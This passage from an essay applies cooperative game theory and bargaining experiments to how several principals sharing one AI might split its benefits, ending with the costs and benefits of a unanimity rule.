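The fixed share can also be zero, in which case A and B divide everything. This is an instance of a general result. In any simple game, the divisions that give the whole benefit to one minimal winning coalition S form a stable set:

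1. Suppose one of these divisions dominates another, so that all the members of some coalition T gain. T must be a winning coalition, since a losing one can't secure anything. Every member of T gets more than zero under the better division, so T lies within S. Since S is minimal, T must be S itself. But S already has the whole benefit under both divisions, so its members can't all gain.
2. Under any division outside the set, S has less than the whole benefit. Its members can take the rest and share it equally among themselves, so they all gain.

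A consortium of nine principals with a quota of five has 126 minimal winning coalitions. Each has its own stable set, in which the other four get nothing.

The theory predicts little because there are so many stable sets. In any division among A, B and C, at least one principal holds less than half. The division belongs to the discriminatory stable set that fixes that principal's share at its current level. Every division is therefore in some stable set, and the theory rules out none of them until we know which standard the principals have adopted. That would depend on custom, alliances or past deals, which the model leaves out.

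Stable sets that treat all principals alike are more informative. With nine principals and a quota of five, one such set contains the 126 divisions that give five principals a fifth each. The matching set for a quota of six, with a sixth each for six principals, is not stable. If four principals hold a quarter each, the other five would prefer a division that gives each of them a sixth, but they are one vote short. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) mentions that the mathematician Raoul Bott worked out the symmetric stable sets of such games for every quota. With a quota of six, the principals form two groups of four, the smallest number that can block a change. Members of the same group hold equal shares, and the ninth principal gets nothing. With a quota of seven, three principals can block a change, so the principals form three groups of three and nobody has to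 be left with nothing.

Von Neumann conjectured that every game has a stable set, but in 1968 William Lucas found a ten-player game that has none, even though its core is not empty. Ray and Vohra (2015) reproduce the game in *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"*. A consortium that divides benefits by vote does have a stable set, because any minimal winning coalition provides one. But stable sets are hard to find in general, and Grabisch and Sudhölter quote the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1987 complaint that there was "no theory, no tools, certainly no algorithms" for them.

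A stable set may also fail to exist when principals choose from a short list. In an earlier example, nine principals with a quota of six preferred model X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by six votes. A set with just one of these models doesn't dominate both of the others, and in a set of two, one dominates the other. So no stable set exists. If four principals have a quota of three and four models beat each other in a circle, there are two stable sets, each containing two models from opposite sides of the circle. Muto (1984), in *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences*, proves that if there are more options than principals, only a veto player guarantees a stable set for all preferences. (For objectives that vary by degrees, the uncovered set is the more common prediction.)

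### The bargaining set

In 1964, Aumann and Michael Maschler proposed the *bargaining set*, which takes the existing coalition as given and considers the threats its members can make against each other. Suppose A and B belong to the same coalition. An *objection* by A against B is a plan for A to form a coalition without B and divide its worth so that every member gets more than they do now. A *counter-objection* by B is a plan for a coalition that includes B but not A. The plan must give each member at least what they get now, and match A's offer to anyone A tried to recruit. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter-objection.

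Suppose that A and B control the AI, and A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 and C gets nothing. A can threaten to leave with C, keeping 0.45 and giving C 0.55. B can't match that offer and still keep 0.6, because only 1 is available, so this division is not in the bargaining set. The partner with less can make a similar threat whenever A and B have unequal shares. If each has a half, A must offer C less than a half to gain anything, and B can match that offer and still keep a half. So (1/2, 1/2, 0) is the only division in the bargaining set when A and B are in control.

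When all three share control, their shares must be equal. If A had less than B, A could leave with C, take very slightly more than its current share and offer C the rest. B couldn't match this without accepting less than it has now. At a third each, every objection fails. For example, if A proposes to leave with C for half each, B can offer C two thirds and keep its own third, leaving A with nothing.

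The theory thus predicts the terms of a deal but not which deal the principals will make. Its definition also covers only two moves, so in the last example it leaves out any new offer A could make in response to B's counter-objection.

Narahari (2012), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, computes the bargaining set for a game that shows why a coalition might prefer to stay small. In terms of a shared AI, suppose A and B can get 60 units of benefit without C, A and C can get 80 without B, and B and C can get 100 without A. All three together get 105. The pairs' worths add up to 240, which is more than twice the joint worth, so the core is empty. Each possible coalition has one division in the bargaining set:

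| Principals in control | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| A and C | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| B and C | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| All three | 15 | 35 | 55 |

Each principal gets the same amount in either of its pairs, and 5 units less if all three stay together. Any pair would therefore rather exclude the third principal. This holds even for A and B, though excluding C would destroy 45 of the 105 units. Narahari suggests that B and C would leave A out, since that loses only 5 units of joint value. But A would accept either partner, and the bargaining set doesn't determine who moves first.

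When principals have unequal power, the bargaining set can contain a range of divisions. In the parliament with 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats and a quota of 51, if the largest party governs with one partner, its share can be anywhere from a half to two thirds. If it took more than two thirds, its partner could join the other two small parties and make each of them an offer the largest party couldn't match. If it took less than a half, it could make another small party an offer that its current partner couldn't match. If all four parties share the money, the largest gets between 2/5 and 4/7 and the others get equal shares. The Shapley value, which gives the largest party half, falls within that range.

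### The kernel and the nucleolus

The *excess* of a coalition is its worth minus what its members receive under a given division, or how much they could gain by acting on their own. A division is in the core when no coalition has a positive excess. If the core is empty, every division gives some coalition a positive excess, but the principals can still choose one that keeps the excesses balanced or small.

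The *kernel*, which Morton Davis and Maschler introduced in 1965, balances excesses between partners. Let A's strength against B be the largest excess of any coalition that includes A but not B. The kernel contains the divisions in which any two partners have equal strength against each other, except where one of them already receives only what it could get alone. When A and B control the AI and C has nothing, each one's best alternative is to join C. The excess is 1 minus A's share for A and 1 minus B's share for B, so each must receive half. When all three share control, the excess of A and C equals B's share, and the excess of B and C equals A's share. A and B must therefore receive equal shares, and the same reasoning applies to every pair, so all three shares are equal. For this game, the kernel and the bargaining set coincide.

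The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second-largest, and so on. In the 2-of-3 game, each pair's excess equals the third principal's share, so the largest excess equals the largest share, which is smallest when everybody gets a third. A pair can then gain at most 1/3, while under a half-and-half split the excluded principal and either partner could gain 1/2 between them.

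With nine principals and equal votes, the nucleolus gives each a ninth of the benefit under every quota. The quota affects only the excess, which is how much more a smallest winning coalition would get by taking the whole benefit. The excess is 4/9 when five votes are enough and 1/9 when eight are needed. In the parliament with a quota of 51, the nucleolus gives the largest party 2/5 and the other three 1/5 each. The largest party and any one partner then have an excess of 2/5, as do the three smaller parties together.

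Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, show that the nucleolus always exists, is unique and lies in the core if the core is not empty. The kernel contains the nucleolus, and the bargaining set contains the kernel. The nucleolus therefore always gives a definite answer, but it may not be a good forecast. They describe it as a principle of equality among coalitions that puts the worst-treated coalition first. Under an equal split, A and B can still take control and gain a sixth each, and the theory doesn't explain why they wouldn't. A charter-writer could use the nucleolus to choose the division that keeps the largest gain from a revolt as small as possible.

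### Farsighted principals

In 1974, John Harsanyi objected that stable sets assume short-sighted coalitions. A coalition might make a temporary move to reach the outcome that will follow. Suppose A and B control the AI, with 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the accepted standard allows any division between them. B could walk out, leaving nobody in control and everybody with nothing, and then return for a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both would prefer this split to nothing, and B would end up ahead. Ray and Vohra define *farsighted stable sets* to account for this. Each coalition in a chain of moves compares its current share with its share at the end, and no coalition can dictate how outsiders divide theirs. Their supplement shows that the three half-and-half splits form such a set. Someone with a half can't get more under any other split in the set, so neither partner has a reason to start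 a chain, and C can't start one alone.

Farsightedness can also limit a veto player. If A must belong to any winning pair, the core gives A everything. Dutta and Vohra (2016), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, explain that Ray and Vohra's farsighted stable sets instead give A a fixed share strictly between 0 and 1 and let B and C split the rest in any way. They object that these sets rely on different coalitions having different expectations about what follows the same move. When everybody must share the same expectations, one solution they construct contains the divisions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) for A, B and C. If A tried to take 0.9 and leave B 0.1, B and C could walk out together and return for 0.2 each. This threat depends on B and C both expecting that return, and the fixed shares could be different, so the theory predicts that A may get less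 than everything but not how much A gets.

A coalition might also have a better move than the one the theory assigns to it. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2019) shows that farsighted stable sets with certain properties survive the requirement that coalitions make their best moves. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to one step in that proof and adds a condition that repairs it.

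### Bargaining with a random proposer

All these theories leave out the order in which people make offers. The political economists David Baron and John Ferejohn made it central to their 1989 model of legislatures. In each round, one of n principals is chosen uniformly at random to propose a division of the benefit. Everyone votes, and if at least q principals agree, including the proposer, the division takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise, a new round begins and a proposer is again chosen at random. A benefit received one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ is at most 1. If δ is 0.9, a round of delay reduces the value by a tenth.

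Assume that principals behave the same way in every round, whatever happened before, and that equally placed principals have equal prospects. The proposer's share follows in four steps:

1. If the first proposal always passes, the principals' expected shares at the start of a round add up to 1. Everyone has the same prospects, so each expects 1/n.
2. A principal that votes a proposal down can therefore expect 1/n in the next round, which is worth δ/n now. It accepts any offer of at least δ/n.
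3. The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own. It offers δ/n to q − 1 principals and nothing to the others.
4. The proposer keeps the rest, which is 1 − δ(q − 1)/n. This is at least as much as the δ/n that the proposer could expect if its proposal failed, so it has no reason to delay.

These shares are consistent with the first step. A principal is the proposer with probability 1/n and one of the partners given a share with probability (q − 1)/n, so its expected share is exactly 1/n.

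When A proposes in the three-principal game and delay costs nothing, A keeps two thirds, one partner gets a third and the other principal gets nothing. For nine principals, the proposer's share depends on the quota and on the cost of delay:

| Votes needed, out of 9 | Principals left with nothing | Proposer's share if δ = 1 | If δ = 0.9 | If δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 56% | 60% | 78% |
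| 6 | 3 | 44% | 50% | 72% |
| 9 | 0 | 11% | 20% | 56% |

Each partner gets 11 percent if δ is 1, 10 percent if it is 0.9 and about 6 percent if it is 0.5. A low δ would fit an AI that will soon be obsolete, or one that the principals need for an emergency. When δ is 0.5, the proposer keeps more than half even under unanimity, because everyone else would rather accept a small share than wait.

Before the proposer is randomly chosen, each principal's expected share is one ninth under every quota, but a lower quota makes that share riskier. With five votes needed and δ at 0.9, a principal gets 60 percent with probability 1/9, 10 percent with probability 4/9 and nothing with probability 4/9. A cautious principal would therefore prefer a higher quota.

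The model predicts minimal winning coalitions because the proposer gives up δ/n of the benefit for each extra vote and gains nothing from it. This prediction can change if excluding principals damages the AI. With nine principals and δ at 0.9, each additional partner receives a tenth of the benefit. If each excluded principal would reduce the AI's value by more than a tenth, for example by withdrawing chips or engineers, the proposer does better by including all nine.

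Uncertainty about what others will accept can also make offers more generous. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) considers a proposer among three players who expects 20 percent of the benefit if the offer fails and has no idea how much a partner will demand. If the chance of acceptance equals the share offered, the proposer's best offer is 40 percent. The proposer then keeps 60 percent, and the third player gets nothing.

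If A gives B a third and C nothing, C could offer B half and both would gain, so the division is not in the core. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, C's offer comes too late because the first division that passes is final. For a shared AI, the division would be final only if the charter forbade the principals to reopen it or a coalition could stop them. The result also assumes that the principals' strategies ignore past behavior. Baron and Ferejohn showed that without this assumption, five or more sufficiently patient members can sustain any division, because they can punish anyone who departs from it.

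Predictions also depend on whether the proposer is chosen at random. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies bargaining over several rounds in which the same agenda-setter makes every proposal, and a proposal that passes becomes the default for the next round. With n principals who have equal votes and any quota q below unanimity, the agenda-setter gets its favorite outcome from any starting point if there are at least n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. With nine principals, three rounds are enough for a quota of five or six, and nine rounds for a quota of eight. A company that runs a consortium's AI and drafts every proposal for dividing the benefits could be such an agenda-setter.

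### The size principle

Riker had already predicted small coalitions in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), but for a different reason. His *size principle* holds that when winners gain only what losers lose, rational and fully informed players who can make side payments form only minimal winning coalitions, because each unnecessary member leaves less for the rest. In practice, Riker expected people to form coalitions only as large as they believe will ensure victory. Principals who aren't sure that everyone will vote as promised may therefore add a spare member or two.

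Riker's argument can also favor coalitions with fewer votes. Suppose five principals hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4 votes and the quota is 51. Any two of the three largest can win, and the two smallest never affect which coalitions win. If winners share the benefit in proportion to their votes, the holder of 26 would get 51 percent by joining the holder of 25, but only 39 percent by joining the holder of 40. The holder of 25 would make the same choice, so the principal with the most votes would get nothing.

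This conclusion depends on proportional sharing. The three largest principals are in the same position as A, B and C, since each can win with either of the others. The bargaining set and the kernel therefore give two partners half each, whatever their votes, so a principal gives up the same share to the holder of 40 as to the holder of 25. Custom would probably determine which rule applies to a shared AI. Partners who paid for the AI in proportion to their votes might expect to share its benefits in the same way.

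Shepsle pointed out in 1974 that the forces pushing winning coalitions toward the minimum size can't keep them there.

### Who is left out, and with how much

For a consortium with equal votes, the theories give these predictions:

| Theory | Three principals, two votes needed | Nine principals, five votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Core | No stable division | No stable division |
| Symmetric stable set, also farsighted | One gets nothing, and the others 1/2 each | Four get nothing, and the others 1/5 each |
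| Discriminatory stable set | One gets a fixed share below 1/2, possibly nothing, and the others divide the rest in any way | For example, four get nothing, and the others divide everything in any way |
| Kernel, if a minimal winning coalition is in control | One gets nothing, and the others 1/2 each | Four get nothing, and the others 1/5 each |
| Nucleolus | Nobody is left out, and each gets 1/3 | Nobody is left out, and each gets 1/9 |
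| Baron–Ferejohn model, with δ = 0.9 | One gets nothing, the proposer 0.7 and its partner 0.3 | Four get nothing, the proposer gets 0.6 and its partners 0.1 each |
| Size principle | One gets nothing | Four get nothing |

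## What do people do in majority and veto experiments?

The theories make different predictions about how many principals a majority leaves out, how evenly its members share, and whether a single veto player ends up with everything. Experimenters test these predictions by paying volunteers, mostly students, according to what their committee decides.

### Choosing a point

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Fiorina and Plott had five-person committees choose a point and paid each member more the closer it was to that member's assigned ideal. They compared the choices with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When a core existed, it consistently predicted the choices best. The choices clustered even when there was no core.

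These results suggest that a committee will find a stable point if one exists, but later experiments cast some doubt on that. In *Experiments on the Core* (1981), McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook let members discuss their choice freely, and found that the existence of a core did not by itself determine what committees chose. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reuses two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but has each committee decide many times. Choices drifted away from the core over the sessions, and an empty core made no noticeable difference to stability.

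A consortium that votes on its AI's objective every year is more like the committees that met repeatedly, so its members may not choose a stable objective even if the charter guarantees that one exists. Fairness could be one reason, since members may abandon a stable objective that benefits them unequally.

### Dividing $25

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested Baron and Ferejohn's model with 40 students in groups of five. Each group divided $25 by majority vote, usually 15 times, and members were paid for four randomly chosen divisions, plus $5 for taking part. All five members wrote down a proposal, and a die roll picked one for the vote. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by a fifth and the group tried again. The students got new identity numbers for each division, so nobody could punish someone for their behavior in an earlier one.

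In half the sessions, the proposal went straight to a vote. In the other half, a second student, also picked at random, could first propose an amendment. Under either rule, the model predicts that the proposer will pay two partners and leave two members with nothing.

| | No amendments: predicted | No amendments: observed | Amendments allowed: predicted | Amendments allowed: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
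| Proposer's own share | $17 | $9 to $10 | $13 | $6 to $7 |
| Proposals leaving two members with almost nothing | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |
| Proposals leaving one member with $1 or less | 0% | 4% | 0% | 44% |
| Proposals giving everyone at least $4 | 0% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| First proposals that passed | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The last row covers all divisions, and the other rows cover the last five in each session, when the students had some practice. At first, most proposals under both rules were close to an equal split. Without amendments, the share of proposals that left two members out rose from 11 percent in the first two divisions to 73 percent in the last two.

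Students voted mainly according to their own share. Without amendments, they voted against all 66 offers below $4 and for 113 of the 118 offers of $5 or more. Five dollars is an equal five-way share of $25, and it seems to have served as a rough minimum. Students who got that much rarely objected when others got nothing.

Proposers could have used this to take more. Frechette and colleagues estimate that a proposer who kept $15 and gave two partners $5 each would have earned $13.38 on average, allowing for the risk of rejection. Those who left two members out kept only $10.37. The researchers ran three more sessions, with 25 divisions each, to test whether practice would close the gap. In these, a graduate student followed a secret rule that led to increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three divisions, the students were asking for $12.05, and equal splits had disappeared. But in the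 three divisions where the graduate student offered partners about the $4 that the model predicts, every partner voted no.

Amendments protected the weaker members because anyone left out had a chance to rewrite the deal. In all 35 cases where a proposal gave a student less than $4, that student chose to amend it. Leaving two members out would therefore have earned a proposer between $5 and $6 on average, compared with a little over $6 for including at least one of them. But amendments also caused delay. A quarter of first proposals failed, and each failure cost the group a fifth of its money. An AI consortium might use a right of amendment to protect small principals without giving them vetoes.

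### Twelve experiments together

In *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2020) pooled twelve experiments on the same model, each with 36 to 240 participants. The stakes ranged from about $1 to $15 per member per game. They counted a member as included if the proposal gave them at least 5 percent.

Sixty-two percent of proposals included only as many members as the vote required, so at most 38 percent included everyone. Groups often proposed splits among all members and rarely rejected them. About 85 percent of first proposals passed.

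Proposers asked for less than predicted in every kind of group. The table gives averages for the sixth to tenth games, where δ is the fraction of the money's value that is left after a round of delay.

| Members | Messages allowed | δ | Predicted share for proposer | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | No | 0.9 | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | No | 1 | 67% | 52% |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 67% | 61% |
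| 5 | No | 0.8 | 68% | 42% |
| 5 | Yes | 0.8 | 68% | 56% |
| 5 | No | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | No | 0.5 | 78% | 26% |

In groups of three, proposers keep close to half on average, which is what the kernel and the symmetric stable set predict for each of two partners. The match is partly a coincidence, because the average mixes two-way deals with splits among all three. Proposers who left somebody out probably took more than half.

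In theory, a proposer should take more when delay costs more, but Baranski and Morton found no significant effect of the discount factor δ on what proposers asked for. Voters did become more likely to accept a given offer when delay cost more. If an AI would soon be obsolete, its principals might therefore reach agreement quickly, though the proposer wouldn't necessarily get a larger share.

Allowing participants to exchange messages brought the results closer to the theory's predictions and made rejections less common, but it did little for the members left out. Baranski and Morton report that, in the transcripts, proposers played voters off against each other and voters asked proposers to exclude somebody else.

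People with more votes behaved differently even when the extra votes didn't affect who could win. In some groups of three, members held different numbers of votes, but any two could win together. Members with more than a third of the votes proposed leaving someone out 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those with less than a third. They also asked for more when they made proposals. This illusion of power faded with practice. Baranski and Morton estimate that it would take about 21 games to disappear from proposals, and principals sharing an AI may never get that much practice.

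The largest departure from the model came after a rejection. Baron and Ferejohn's prediction assumes that players ignore the past, but in groups of three, members who had rejected a proposal next offered its proposer an average of 17 percent and each other 32 percent. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021), the published version of the analysis, suggests that fear of such revenge may stop proposers from asking for more. It also describes the outcomes as "qualitatively in line" with the model, a more favorable assessment than the working paper's. That seems fair for who gets included, but not for how much the proposer gets.

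Proposers may also do worse when later rounds are hard to predict. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol know that they will propose in that order over three rounds. If the third round comes, Carol will leave Alice out. Alice will therefore accept a share of zero from Bob in the second round, and Bob will take everything. Carol can foresee this, so she will accept a share of zero from Alice in the first. If everyone reasons this far, the first proposer gets the whole benefit. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* reports a laboratory test of three-player majority games that varied how predictable future bargaining power was. The divisions became more equal as the games became more complex.

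### When the last agreement stays in force

All of those games ended as soon as a division passed. In a consortium, a division would normally stay in force until the members voted to replace it. Battaglini and Palfrey studied this case in *The dynamics of distributive politics* (2012). In each round, the committee chose by majority between its current division and a randomly selected member's proposal. The winning division set that round's payoffs and became the current division for the next round.

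Participants played the same game as A, B and C in the first example, where every division lost to another. They also voted much as A, B and C had, comparing their own shares in the present round and giving little thought to later ones. But the current division tended to survive, even though the core was empty and the rules allowed a new majority in every round. Battaglini and Palfrey describe the current division as having great inertia.

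### One veto player

If one principal has a veto, the core gives that principal everything. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) reached a similar conclusion with a model of successive offers, in which members without a veto earn nothing in any equilibrium. This result is weaker when delay lowers payoffs. Suppose three members are equally likely to propose, and a proposal needs the veto player's vote and one other. Let v be the veto player's expected share and w the expected share of each other member.

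1. The shares add up to 1, so v + 2w = 1.
2. A member without a veto proposes with probability 1/3, and then gives the veto player δv and keeps 1 − δv. With probability 1/6, it is the partner whom the veto player picks, and it gets δw. So w = (1 − δv)/3 + δw/6.
3. Replacing v with 1 − 2w gives w = 2(1 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

If each failed vote destroys half of the money, each ordinary member can expect 29 percent and the veto player 43 percent. If each failed vote destroys only 5 percent, each ordinary member can expect 8 percent and the veto player 84 percent.

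*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested both cases, which Sung (2007, *Dissertation abstract*) calls urgent and non-urgent committees. The experiment had 150 participants in groups of three, with $30 to divide in each game and one game in ten chosen for payment. Veto players who made the proposal got more than other proposers did, but they did not take all that their position allowed. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto players. Committees with a veto player also took longer to decide, which cost them money because each failure to agree shrank the total.

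Baranski and Morton's review describes another experiment, with 160 participants, in which enlarging the committee took away one member's veto. The other members gained substantially, as predicted. A consortium could weaken a dominant principal in the same way by admitting another principal, if the dominant one could not veto the admission.

### How quickly a veto player's share grows

One game may be too short to show what a veto can do. In Nunnari's (2021) *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, a committee of three divided 60 tokens in each round. A proposal needed the votes of the veto player and at least one other member to pass. Otherwise, the previous division applied again. A computer drew the first division at random, and each game ended at a random time.

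Nunnari's theory predicts that the veto player's share will approach the whole, but that the veto player will have to give another member a share in return for its vote at each step. Suppose the veto player and B hold half each and C has nothing, and a benefit one round later is worth three quarters as much. In the equilibrium, C demands a quarter of the total for its vote, because it might get to propose in a later round and take B's half. The veto player then holds three quarters and can do the same to C with B's help. Each time the veto player proposes, the other members' joint share halves. If B or C proposes, the veto player keeps what it has and the proposer takes the rest.

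The results followed this pattern, and the veto player's share ratcheted upward. How fast it rose depended on the participants' *patience*, meaning how much weight the experiment gave to later rounds.

| | More patient committees | Less patient committees |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed, out of those voted on | 469 of 844 | 531 of 824 |
| Veto player's average gain when its own proposal passed | 7.7 tokens | 12.8 tokens |
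| Veto player's average gain when another member's proposal passed | 3.9 tokens | 6.8 tokens |
| Chance per round that a division including all three members kept doing so | 80% | 55% |
| Chance per round of moving from a two-way deal with the veto player to near-total control by it | 14% | 24% |

The veto player gained an average of about 3 of the 60 tokens per round in the more patient committees and 6 in the less patient ones, counting failed votes. At the rates in the table, a third of the more patient committees that began by including everyone would still be doing so without interruption after five rounds, compared with only about one in twenty of the less patient ones. No committee moved away once the veto player held nearly all the tokens.

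The two members without a veto could have slowed the process by refusing to undercut each other, but they seldom managed it. Successful proposals by the veto member took an average of 17 to 21 tokens from the richer of these two and gave about 8 or 9 of them to the poorer one. When a member without a veto proposed, the other usually lost tokens.

The core's prediction therefore fits where play is heading better than it fits the next vote. Even near-total control took time, and random endings probably stopped many games before the veto player reached it. Nunnari's theory also suggests a remedy, which this experiment did not test: if only the members without a veto may make proposals, the veto player can't improve on its first share. Letting the veto player propose less often would only delay the core outcome.

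### Language models as negotiators

People might one day use AI systems to negotiate for them, and these systems may behave differently from human negotiators. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One representative made a final offer from a list of plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a known fallback payment.

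GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Each list of plans included one that was better than the fallback for everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, two offers passed, both good for all three groups. When the two other representatives could make counteroffers under unanimity, they never proposed the plan that was better for everyone.

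A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played only under unanimity. In one game, the fallback gave the three representatives 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative publicly asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60. The first instead offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and all three got the fallback.

In 60 games, the representative who stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended in such an agreement. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 games did. Half of the plans on each list were good for everyone, so choosing at random would have put one to the vote about half the time. Voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative facing a loss rejected each of the other 83. The proposer had all the information it needed to predict these votes but failed to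 take them into account.

These results cover two models, each playing all three roles, with a short list of plans and a single final offer. They can't show whether models would cycle between divisions, because no game let the models reopen a division. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and stronger models might count votes correctly, which could make them better at finding a coalition that excludes someone under majority rule.

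*Digital Pantheon* (2026) uses language-model agents to represent Belgian parties in coalition talks and compares the resulting text with the agreement the real parties adopted. It studies what goes into a coalition's program, so it does not test how a majority would divide a fixed benefit.

### From students to states and firms

Frechette and colleagues acknowledge that their student subjects are less experienced than politicians, bargain over trivial sums, and lack the expert staff that real negotiators have. The small sums may matter less than they seem to. Frechette and colleagues note that people reject low offers even at much higher stakes in the simplest bargaining experiment, where one person proposes a division and another accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They also point out that real coalition governments share out ministries more evenly than Baron and Ferejohn's model implies.

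Some other differences point toward more exclusion. In Baranski and Morton's pooled data, practice and communication both made minimal winning coalitions more common. Their review also covers an experiment with 105 participants in which teams acting as one player excluded more members and took larger shares as proposers than individuals did. Government and company delegations are teams that talk to each other, and many have long bargaining experience, so the equal splits that students often proposed are probably a poor guide to what a consortium would do.

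A longer relationship could work in the other direction. Most of these experiments hid who had done what in earlier games, whereas states remember for decades. If students punished a greedy proposer one round later, a principal that lost a vote might retaliate in trade or security, where the AI's charter does not apply. None of these experiments measures how large that effect would be.

Another weakness is that participants are assigned their preferences, which matters especially for evidence about choosing an AI's objective. In *Majoritarian Bargaining over Budgetary Divisions and Policy* (Baranski, Haas and Morton, 2020), participants bargained over a sum of money together with a donation to a real political interest group. They gave up money to get the policy they preferred, and bargaining went differently in experiments with artificial policies. The compromises in Fiorina and Plott's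 committees might be harder to reach when members believe in their positions.

The experiments show most clearly that majorities learn to exclude others and that veto players gain over time. The percentages depend on the group's size, the rules and what people consider a fair share of $25. The experimenters enforced every agreement and kept the voting rule fixed. No majority could take the money and end the game for everyone else, so the committees' stability was observed in settings where the losers could expect another vote or another game.

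## What does unanimity cost, and who gains by holding out?

In laboratory experiments, committees took longer to decide when even one member had a veto. Under unanimity, every principal has one. This makes any division of an AI's benefits stable, but every decision then needs everyone's consent, and any principal can withhold it to get better terms.

### Two costs of a voting rule

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh the benefits and drawbacks of unanimity by imagining someone who chooses a voting rule without knowing which decisions will come up or which side of them they will be on. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* explains the argument with two curves. *External costs* are the harm a member expects from decisions that go against its interests. They are highest if any single member can decide for everybody,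 and they fall to zero under unanimity. *Decision costs* are the time and effort members spend on reaching agreement, and they rise with the quota. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two.

Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* notes that few scholars had analyzed the second curve, so scholars had overlooked what the chapter calls the only rational economic reason to choose a rule short of unanimity.

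Suppose nine principals vote once a week on how to use their AI. The proposer offers a deal to q − 1 others, just enough to reach the quota q, and leaves out the rest. Each of them independently accepts with probability 3/4. If any of them refuses, the group tries again a week later, so agreement takes (4/3)^(q − 1) weeks on average. Being left out is as bad for a principal as 18 weeks of delay, and everyone is equally likely to be left out.

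| Votes needed, out of 9 | Expected weeks of bargaining | Expected harm from being left out, in weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 6 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

A quota of eight is best here, but only by a small margin. If being left out were less bad than about 9 weeks of delay, five votes would be best, and if it were worse than about 22 weeks, unanimity would be. The right quota therefore depends on the decision. Miller and Vanberg point out that Buchanan and Tullock's argument allows a higher quota for tax increases than for routine matters, and perhaps unanimity for changes to the constitution itself. A consortium could likewise settle a maintenance schedule by majority and require everyone's consent to expel a member.

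The example assumes that principals are equally easy to satisfy under every quota. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to bargain harder when each of them has a veto. If each principal's chance of accepting fell from 75 to 70 percent under unanimity, the expected bargaining time would rise from 10 weeks to 17. Being left out would then have to be as bad as about 89 weeks of delay for unanimity to be the best rule.

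Their argument also depends on people not knowing their future position. A principal that owns most of a consortium's chips can guess that it will rarely be left out, so it may prefer a low quota, while a small principal wants a high one.

### Wicksell's case for unanimity

In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell defended unanimity as a way to achieve whatever justice is possible in taxation, in an essay translated into English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell, 1958). He called it a "blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that does nothing for them or even harms them (quoted in DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*, on the blog Cafe Hayek). If every taxpayer must agree to both the spending and how its cost is shared, nobody pays more than the activity is worth to them. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains that the vote itself matches what people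 pay to what they get.

Suppose five principals are considering a security upgrade for their AI that costs 100. It is worth 40, 30, 25, 15 and 10 to them, or 120 in total. If each pays 20, the last two lose, but under majority rule the other three can still pass the plan. Under unanimity, they would have to find charges that everyone accepts, such as 33, 25, 21, 13 and 8. Such charges exist for any project whose total value exceeds its cost.

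Now suppose the upgrade is worth only 30, 30, 25, 5 and 0 to the five principals, or 90 in total. With equal charges, three of them still gain, so a majority would pass a plan that costs 10 more than it is worth. No way of sharing the cost could win everyone's consent, so unanimity stops wasteful projects as well as unfair ones.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*, Wicksell accepted approval by about three quarters or seven eighths, because full unanimity would make agreement too difficult. With nine principals, that is seven or eight votes. He also noted that just taxation presupposes a just distribution of property. This is a serious limit for a shared AI, because a rule that requires everyone's consent to any change also protects a principal that began with an unfair share of control.

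### The price of a consent that everyone needs

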